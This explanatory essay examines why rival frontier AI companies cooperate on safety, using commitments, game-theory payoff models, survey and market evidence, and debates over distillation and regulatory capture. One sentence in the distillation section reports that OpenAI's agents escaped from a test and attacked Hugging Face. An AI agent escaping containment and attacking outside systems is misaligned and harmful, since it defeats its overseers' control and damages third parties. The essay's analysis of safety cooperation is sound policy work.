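# Why AI companies cooperate on safety: reputation, commercial interest and fear of catastrophe

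## What do AI companies do together on safety, and why might they do it?

A small number of companies, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete fiercely for customers, researchers and computing power, but since 2023 they have also worked together on safety by signing joint promises, founding a shared industry body and, in one case, testing each other's models. Safety cooperation means rival companies agreeing to adopt, disclose, check or pay for safety measures together.

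Most cooperation between AI companies on safety rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make. A company can usually drop such a promise, and whether it does depends largely on why it made it. It may want people to trust it. It may expect the promise to make it more money in some other way. Or its leaders may believe that AI could kill enormous numbers of people, and want to prevent that. These motives fail under different conditions, so it matters which one is strongest.

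### The joint steps so far

- July 2023, the White House commitments: leading AI companies met at the White House and promised a set of voluntary safety measures.
- July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for AI safety, only a week after the White House meeting, as McKay, in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum*, pointed out.
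- May 2024, the Seoul commitments: at a summit that the UK and South Korea ran together, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.
- Summer 2025, mutual testing: Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models and published the results on the same day.
- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI): Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised internal controls and outside audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
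- September 2026, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own, and their model is FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported.

Looser declarations continue to appear. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside six governments. They agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch of the Dumfries House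 Principles at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Different companies take part each time, and a missing signature is weak evidence of indifference, since Google was helping to plan the Standards Authority when it stayed out of the Paris call.

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest standing body of the group. Its four founders announced it jointly on 26 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), and gave it the tasks of advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and academics, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year they planned to build a public library of technical tests and to set up secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. They modelled the channels on responsible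 disclosure in cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it to the people who can fix it before making it public.

To join the Forum, an organisation had to build frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to take part in joint work. The founders defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing ones, which kept membership small. They announced no penalty for members that failed to meet these requirements. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier company outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

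Mutual testing exposes a company to more risk than signing a commitment does, because a rival can publish what it finds. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in June and early July 2025, Anthropic's researchers put four OpenAI models and two of their own through simulated situations built to tempt a model into harmful action. Each company loosened some safety filters so that the other could run its tests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

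OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-testing was limited because all the models were already on the market, so no result could have delayed a release, and because the companies shared their findings with each other before publishing. In September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding version, which would again cover only commercially available models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, stressed that nobody had presented the deal as complete.

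### Three motives

A company acts on the reputation motive when it wants customers, recruits, investors, the public or governments to trust it. For example, it might test its chatbot with unusual care because it expects customers to leave after a bad accident. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, openly appealed to this motive in July 2026 when he proposed a body to test the strongest models before release. According to TechCentral, he said that being tested would show that a laboratory matters, and he called this a "prestige kind of asset".

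The commercial motive is the prospect of any profit that doesn't depend on being trusted. Companies can split the cost of research that all of them need, or protect their technology from copying. They can also back a safety rule that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. When the Forum launched, Confino (2023) reported an interviewee's warning that policymakers must guard against lax policies virtually co-written by the companies that stand to gain. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, feared instead that the rules would shut out everyone but the big companies. He accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with the companies he accused, and Cohere had itself signed the Seoul commitments, so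 his accusation needs as much scrutiny as their promises.

The catastrophic-risk motive is that company leaders believe AI could cause mass death or loss of human control, and want to prevent it. Founders who think a future model could wipe out humanity would want their rivals to be careful even if this did nothing for their own company's reputation or sales. Many people in the industry reject the belief. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

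Reputation is worth separating from other commercial motives, although economists usually treat it as one more source of profit, because it depends on an audience. A company earns trust only through what outsiders can see or might find out, and only while they care. Sharing research costs and burdening rivals are profitable whether or not anyone is watching. So a company that cares mainly about its reputation has reason to keep the promises outsiders can check, neglect the rest, and relax once public attention moves on. The remedies differ too, since more publicity strengthens a company's reputational reasons for care but gives a company that supports a rule to burden its rivals little reason to stop if the rule is popular.

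Commercial and reputational reasons can be hard to tell apart. If a bank pays extra for a model because its own trials found fewer errors, the developer has a commercial reason to be careful. If the bank can't run such trials and pays extra because it believes the developer is careful, the reason is reputational.

Companies can also have mixed motives, partly because the people in them want different things. A founder may fear extinction while an investor approves the same safety budget because an accident would hurt the share price, and a board may sign a pledge mainly to keep a government friendly. Staff can disagree with their leaders even when they share a fear. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. That same month Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as The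 Straits Times reported. The signatories of the White House Accord wrote of both building "trust with customers and the public" and "ensuring a safe future for everyone", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

A company can profit from cooperating on safety and still be sincere about it. Bowman and colleagues said that they had learned about weaknesses in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's tests, and had improved their own tools by testing OpenAI's models. Both gains make AI safer, and both are worth money to Anthropic. It is more useful to ask whether a company would keep cooperating if one of its reasons disappeared.

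### Why careful companies might still cut corners

Much of the debate about cooperation between AI companies starts from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so they had an obvious interest in the subject. They called their analysis the beginning of a research programme.

In most industries, they observed, customers, courts and regulators punish companies that neglect safety. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a model is, and many of the people an AI accident would hurt are not customers. Speed may also be very valuable, because the first company to build a new kind of system can win users, data and talent. When one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind unless they cut theirs too. If they all do it, they end up in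 roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each expects to gain by not doing so. The table shows one company's payoff, using invented numbers for illustration.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 10 | 2 |

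A company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The rival reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2, when both could have had 6. Askell and colleagues compare the expected values of the two choices. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful makes sense when 6p + 0(1 − p) is greater than 10p + 2(1 − p), which never happens with these numbers. Even complete trust isn't enough here, because a company certain that its rival will be careful does best by taking advantage of that and rushing.

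Now suppose that customers and regulators punish a company that rushes alone, so that its payoff falls from 10 to 4. Taking care is then the better choice whenever 6p is greater than 4p + 2(1 − p), that is, whenever p is above one half. Whether to cooperate now depends on how confident a company is that the other will too. If the payoff from rushing together also falls from 2 to 1, say because of accidents, p only has to be above one third.

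Askell and colleagues used this comparison to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark gave everyday examples of most of them in a plain-language summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). The paper does not sort the factors by motive, but they are fairly easy to match to motives.

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Motive it appeals to |
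|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful too | Companies disclose what they spend on safety | None alone; it lets any motive lead to cooperation |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | Fraud specialists from different companies compare methods | Mainly commercial |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if a rival is careless | EU rules on lead-free solder keep non-compliant electronics off the market | Commercial, and catastrophic risk where the feared loss is a disaster |
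| Low advantage | A company gains little by being careless alone | A non-standard USB connector fits almost nothing | Commercial; reputation if customers punish carelessness |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all are careless | The US nuclear industry created its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | Reputation and catastrophic risk |

In the table, "trust" means trust between rival companies, while the reputation motive concerns the trust of customers or voters. A company that opens its work to outside scrutiny gives both its competitors and the public evidence for deciding whether to trust it. Askell and colleagues thought such openness was critical if reputation was to make cooperation more stable.

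Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Cooperation between rivals is not good in itself, however. Askell and colleagues noted that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but one that benefits the public. Gomez's "cartel" charge amounts to the claim that the big laboratories are escaping competition that benefits customers. Whether he is right depends on what a particular agreement restricts.

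Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simple. It assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, although latecomers often do better in other markets. It treats companies as either careful or careless, with nothing in between, and leaves out those that cut corners without realising it. Modelling a single round is also too pessimistic, because companies deal with each other for years and can retaliate against a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves. But Askell and colleagues worried that if AI progress becomes very fast, the contest may look more like a single round, and the threat of later retaliation would deter companies less.

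For most of the paper they assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this and warned that treating companies that way could help make it true. They called it a worst case because they thought other motives, such as wanting to help people, would rarely push against responsible development. Fear of catastrophe seems to be an exception. According to the paper, a cautious company may expect serious harm if a reckless rival gets ahead, which increases what it stands to lose if it cooperates and the rival does not. Founders who take that danger seriously have a reason to slow down together with their rivals, but also a reason to race if they doubt that the rivals will slow down.

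## How can concern for reputation make rivals cooperate?

A frontier AI company has its own reputation and also shares in the reputation of its industry. Its own reputation affects whether customers, recruits, investors and governments prefer it to other AI companies. A company that wants a better reputation than its rivals therefore has a reason to be more careful than they are, and they may then copy it to keep up. An accident at one company can also damage the reputation of the whole industry, so companies that worry about this have a reason to make their rivals more careful, which usually takes an agreement.

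### The race to the top

Dario Amodei calls the process by which AI companies copy each other's good practices a "race to the top", and it is a large part of his case for Anthropic's existence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways in which one company's good practices spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match those practices. Its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it.

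Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he wrote that many of them joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have told them. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him saying at a 2024 conference that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it" and before long has a team doing the same thing. For customers and the media, he claimed a similar effect only "sometimes".

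Recruits who turn down a careless company change its payoffs in the same way as the customers and regulators in the earlier example. The company no longer gains by rushing while its rival is careful, and the two don't have to negotiate anything.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, liked the idea but doubted that rivals learn the right lesson from it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice to show that they do. The company that lost the candidate then gets a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thought the effects were usually good anyway, and he may be right, since a rival that adopts a safety practice for a mistaken reason has still adopted it. But the rival could drop the practice once it found out that recruits cared more about pay. Outsiders also have little evidence beyond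 Amodei's word, because he didn't name the practices or the companies that copied them.

Even when a rival adopts Anthropic's practices, it may have other reasons for doing so. Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's, but that large laboratories under similar pressure from regulators might have developed them in parallel. Similarly, Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI followed, as Amodei's theory predicts. But the White House Accord also advocated similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

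Amodei acknowledged that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gain in safety isn't worth the extra speed, especially as a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but says that it would influence its rivals less. They disagree about whether the extra safety that a leader induces outweighs the extra speed, and neither offered a measurement. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, for example by holding its Mythos model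 back for four months.

### Do customers, recruits and investors reward safety?

Customers reacted strongly to a dispute about safeguards in late February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contract and blacklisted the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics company Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the previous day. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and its subscription revenue also rose. But the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was soon only 2% lower than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

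It's also hard to tell what those users were rewarding. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to red lines for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. Some people calling for a boycott also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump. Users probably reacted more to how the two companies looked than to the terms of their contracts. The government, meanwhile, punished Anthropic for the same refusal that app users applauded, so a company that wants a good reputation has to decide whose approval it wants.

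Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concluded that trust is "earned through use rather than reputation".

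People who already trust Claude may be more likely to start using it, which would produce the same gap. But people who hadn't used the products trusted ChatGPT and Google's Gemini more than Claude, at 54% and 60%, so Anthropic's emphasis on safety hadn't earned it a better reputation than its larger rivals among non-users. If Zou is right about the cause, much of the trust in Claude is like that of the bank that tests a model before buying it, and the motive for earning it is commercial. The same may be true of corporate buyers. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business, but these customers can test a model themselves.

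People are willing to pay for verified safety, at least when their own data is at stake. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 610 participants were offered a label that revealed without error whether future AI systems had data security problems. On average, they were willing to pay slightly more for it than economic theory would predict. Zou's respondents valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month. In both cases, the harm would fall on the customer. A safeguard against an engineered pandemic mostly protects strangers, and customers have less reason to pay for it because they get the protection whether or not they pay.

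Staff movements fit Amodei's account better. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, against 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (*#2 AI Labs*). Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same imbalance. When Meta offered some researchers pay packages of $100 million that summer, Amodei said that far fewer people left Anthropic than left other companies, and that some wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2025).

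These numbers don't show why people chose Anthropic. Google DeepMind kept 78% of its staff for two years, almost as large a share, without making safety so central to its pitch. Money is another explanation, because Anthropic's employees held shares in a fast-growing company. When it went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, Fore reported, so refusing Meta was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. Amodei has worried that some new recruits come for the money, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's*, which drew on an Axios report.

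The Next Web made a reasonable case in the other direction, arguing that once every laboratory can pay millions, only a company's mission can set it apart to recruits. Researchers who are already rich can also choose an employer on principle. But they also want computing power and influence over what the company builds, and a company at the frontier can offer both whatever its safety record. The recruits who care most about safety may also be the quickest to turn against Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between the newly public company and the safety movement that helped create it.

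There is little sign that investors reward AI companies for safety. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted the themes of 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into kinds of risk, then tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Only the category labelled misinformation had a reliable effect. The most sensitive shares earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The peaks in this category came mostly from news about AI laws and policy, including the companies' voluntary safety commitments, and Shen attributes the effect to investors' concern about how clear the rules are. News about failures of AI systems, a separate category, didn't show enough of a pattern to test. Shen studied the stock market as a whole, so investors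 might still reward one careful laboratory. Anthropic's own shares had risen 26% by the end of November, but they had traded for less than two weeks, and nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to its safety record rather than its sales.

### When one company's accident hurts them all

Suppose that ten AI companies of equal size sell similar products, and that an accident at any of them costs the industry 100 in lost sales and new regulation. The public can't tell the companies apart, so each loses 10. A company could prevent its own accident by taking a precaution that costs 15. The precaution would save the industry 100 but the company only 10, so the company would lose money by taking it. If all ten skip the precaution and each has an accident, every company loses 100.

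A joint standard solves the problem by committing all ten companies to the precaution. Each then spends 15 and loses nothing to accidents, which leaves it 85 better off. An industry may therefore want common rules even if no member would take the precaution alone. Each member is still tempted to break the standard while the other nine follow it, because it would then lose 10 from its own accident instead of spending 15. To deter this free riding, a standard needs some way to check and punish members.

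The result in this example depends on the public being unable to tell the companies apart. If people can partly tell them apart, the company that has the accident might lose 28 of the 100 and the other nine 8 each. The precaution then saves that company 28 and costs 15, so the company will pay for it without an agreement. The more clearly customers and regulators can see who is at fault, the less an industry needs joint standards to protect its reputation.

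Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, called a shared reputation a "reputation commons", comparing it to a common pasture that each farmer has a reason to overgraze. Following the economist Jean Tirole, they explained that groups have collective reputations because outsiders observe individual members imperfectly and judge them partly by what others in the group have done. Companies can also suffer for each other's conduct when governments treat them alike. The US government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Activists sometimes pick a target almost arbitrarily, so even careful companies are at risk.

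Barnett and King followed the share prices of American chemical companies after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the years after Bhopal the average fall was about 1.1%, almost as much as the 1.4% or so that companies at fault lost per accident over the whole period. The industry responded with a joint safety programme. Barnett and King also cited earlier research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall.

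A disaster seems to make people see each small accident that follows as a warning about the whole industry. An executive at the oil company Amoco complained after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 that the public had painted his company "with the same brush".

AI companies' reputations may be especially vulnerable to one another's failures. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two preregistered experiments with about 700 people in each. Participants read about an assistant, either a human or an AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, people thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, with no significant difference between humans and AIs. In the second, the assistant had a name and the researchers asked about humans or AIs in general. People still thought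 worse of AIs in general, but not of humans.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found in 13 preregistered studies of government services, with 3,724 participants, that people generalise from an AI's failure more broadly than from a human's. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, suggested this is because the public sees AI systems as more alike than people are. The damage from a failure spreads to another company when outsiders easily connect the two and think the fault is typical of both. Their example was a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which injured a pedestrian and led to wider distrust of self-driving cars.

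The experiments measured opinions about imaginary AIs, and participants did not have to choose a company. Actual users do distinguish between companies. Zou's respondents ranked the assistants differently, and the Pentagon dispute led people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have separate reputations as well as a shared one. The shared reputation probably matters most after a disaster that people blame on AI itself, and least in a scandal about one company's conduct.

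### Why repeated dealings help

A company that cheats now can lose its gains later if it deals with the same rivals and customers for years. Economists model this as a repeated game. Each company earns R in every period when all of them show restraint. A company that cheats earns more in that period, T, but restraint then breaks down and it earns only P in every later period. The weight a company puts on the next period compared with this one is d, a number between 0 and 1. A company has a low d if it is impatient or doubts the contest will last.

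Restraint is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that restraint is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which can be rearranged as:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 10, T = 14 and P = 4, a company gains 4 by cheating and then loses 6 in every later period. The threshold is 4/10, so the company will show restraint if it values the next period at least 40% as much as the present one. With the payoffs from the earlier table (R = 6, T = 10 and P = 2), the threshold is 50%.

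The breakdown can come from rivals who retaliate by cutting corners themselves, or from customers who stop buying. Adam Smith was writing about customers in a passage reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. He argued that a dealer who makes perhaps 20 contracts a day can't gain much by cheating, because "the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose". For such a dealer the next period is only minutes away, so d is close to 1. An AI company that believes the next two years will settle the contest has a much lower d. Askell and colleagues raised this worry about very fast progress.

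The size of the punishment matters too. If customers forgive quickly, so that the company earns 8 instead of 4 after it cheats, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67. ChatGPT's quick recovery after the Pentagon dispute suggests that consumers' anger may be a fairly mild punishment.

### Cheating that nobody notices

So far the model assumes that everyone notices cheating at once. Suppose instead that others notice it with probability q in each period. A company that cheats once still gains T − R immediately. With probability q it is caught and then loses R − P in every later period, and those losses are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

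d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

With the same payoffs of 10, 14 and 4, the weight a company must put on the future rises steeply as cheating becomes harder to detect.

| Chance of noticing cheating in a period (q) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.93 |

A company with a d of 0.7 would therefore keep a promise if others were sure to notice a breach, but break an equally important promise if others had only a one-in-four chance of noticing. If others have no chance of noticing (q = 0), no finite loss of trust would deter the company, because it would never suffer that loss.

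Outsiders see a company's published policies, product launches and public accidents. They can't easily see how thoroughly it tested a model or what its staff found but didn't disclose. Companies often leave even public incidents out of what they tell shareholders. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, compared incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant risk for only half of the incidents that could be matched, and covered technical failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggested that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account.

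Independent checking can raise q. Barnett and King listed the conditions under which membership of an industry body is good evidence that a company is careful. Joining has to be worthwhile for careful companies but too burdensome for careless ones, an auditor or another credible outsider has to verify compliance, and customers or regulators have to be able to reward and punish companies individually. A body that admits companies on their word and never expels them gives the public little reason to trust a member more than a non-member. The outside audits promised in the White House Accord would come closer to meeting these conditions if people outside the companies learn the results.

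Inspection also has drawbacks for the companies beyond the embarrassment it may cause. Mowshowitz observed that the laboratories were letting embedded evaluators in but withholding some of the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He had found the risk reports that AI companies publish on their models valuable, often because they contained details that embarrassed the companies, but he didn't see how to write a reporting rule that a company like xAI or Meta couldn't game if it wanted to.

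## When does safety cooperation serve a company's commercial interest?

AI companies can profit from safety cooperation by protecting their technology, splitting the cost of tests, preventing or shaping regulation, and raising their rivals' costs. Unlike the reputation motive, this commercial motive doesn't depend on an audience.

### Protecting technology from copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models (published in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). The report concerned distillation, which means training a cheaper student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller versions, and let outside developers do it for products that don't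 compete with theirs, but they object when a competitor does it without permission.

Copying threatens revenue because most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $2 billion creating a model, sells each unit of work for $5 and pays $1 to run it. It breaks even after 500 million units. A competitor with the same running cost distils a near copy for $50 million and charges $2. If the developer matches that price, it must sell 2 billion units to break even, while the competitor needs only 50 million. Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so customers can run the models themselves. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to an anonymous person familiar with their findings.

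The companies also argue that distillation is a safety risk. A developer can train a model on another model's useful answers without teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, so distilled models may lack the safeguards that would stop them from helping someone create a deadly pathogen. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and called this a threat to national security.

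The danger is plausible, but any capable model without safeguards poses it, including one trained without copying another company's model. Models with fewer restrictions can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity requests kept Hugging Face from using it to investigate, so the company turned to GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The American companies also haven't shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

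Even if the safety argument were wrong, the companies would still have a reason to share what they know, because they would lose customers to cheap copies. The commercial motive is therefore enough to explain this cooperation, even if the companies also sincerely believe the safety argument. The Forum's founders announced its information channels in 2023 as a way to deal with risks to the public. By 2026 its members were also using the Forum to counter breaches of their terms of service.

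This kind of cooperation is easier to sustain than a promise to be careful. A company that rushes while its rivals hold back can win their customers, but one that lets a copier through mostly creates a new competitor for itself. Members therefore need little trust in each other and no penalties, and they don't have to slow down.

Anthropic has proposed that safety law should help protect AI models from being copied. Its June 2026 policy framework, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises, would have companies report distillation attacks to a government agency. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Unlike the other threats on that list,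 data extraction largely endangers the companies, although it also endangers the public if the copied models lose their safeguards.

### Splitting the cost of tests

Suppose four companies each need a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and developing one costs $20 million. If they develop it together and split the cost equally, each spends $5 million instead of $20 million. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several arrangements with this advantage, including standard tests, shared computing power for safety work, and exchanges of methods that save laboratories from repeating each other's research.

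Tests are worth paying for partly because accidents are expensive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced, he added that customers already punished models that behaved unpredictably, and he described careful development as "simply good business".

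Concern for reputation can discourage companies from sharing safety tests. A company that wants customers to see it as the safest gives up part of its lead when it shares its best tests with rivals, while a company that only wants to save money loses nothing by sharing them.

Companies have a commercial reason to stop sharing once the information would help a rival build a better product. The cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September is consistent with this. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that each would give the other access to its commercial models through the interface that paying customers use, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. Neither company would reveal much that a paying customer couldn't already see. But the companies may also have limited the 2025 exercise to released models because they feared that working together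 on unreleased ones would attract competition regulators, as Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

### Heading off or shaping regulation

Companies may cooperate voluntarily to persuade lawmakers that new laws are unnecessary, or to set a standard that lawmakers later copy. Both aims were attractive in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and California's governor had ordered work on a "kill switch" for rogue models. A company could sensibly prefer a milder rule to no rule if having no rule made a ban more likely. Even Sacks, who opposed new regulation, argued that a voluntary slowdown would give the companies "breathing room" for a better conversation than Sanders's.

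OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company would work on industry standards "with or without government support" and that these would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. He also backed two bipartisan proposals in Congress on AI risk. A company that only wanted to head off regulation would have opposed them, so his support is some evidence against that motive. The evidence is weak, though, because Congress had little chance of passing anything before the end of the year, and a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass.

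Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) gave a more general reason to suspect that companies want regulation. American lobbyists reported spending $5.3 billion to influence the federal government in 2025, one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main market regulators, and the Italian newspaper concluded that companies were not spending this money to get fewer rules. The total doesn't show this, because it includes lobbying against rules, and some of that lobbying may have succeeded. But it is reasonable to expect companies to prefer rules that suit them.

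### The argument that the companies want to capture their regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, which no company can legally do for itself. The companies in an industry are few and each has a lot at stake, so they organise, unlike their many customers, who each lose only a little. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

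Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why captured rules can be popular. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers had a financial reason to support the same laws, because legal sellers had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them.

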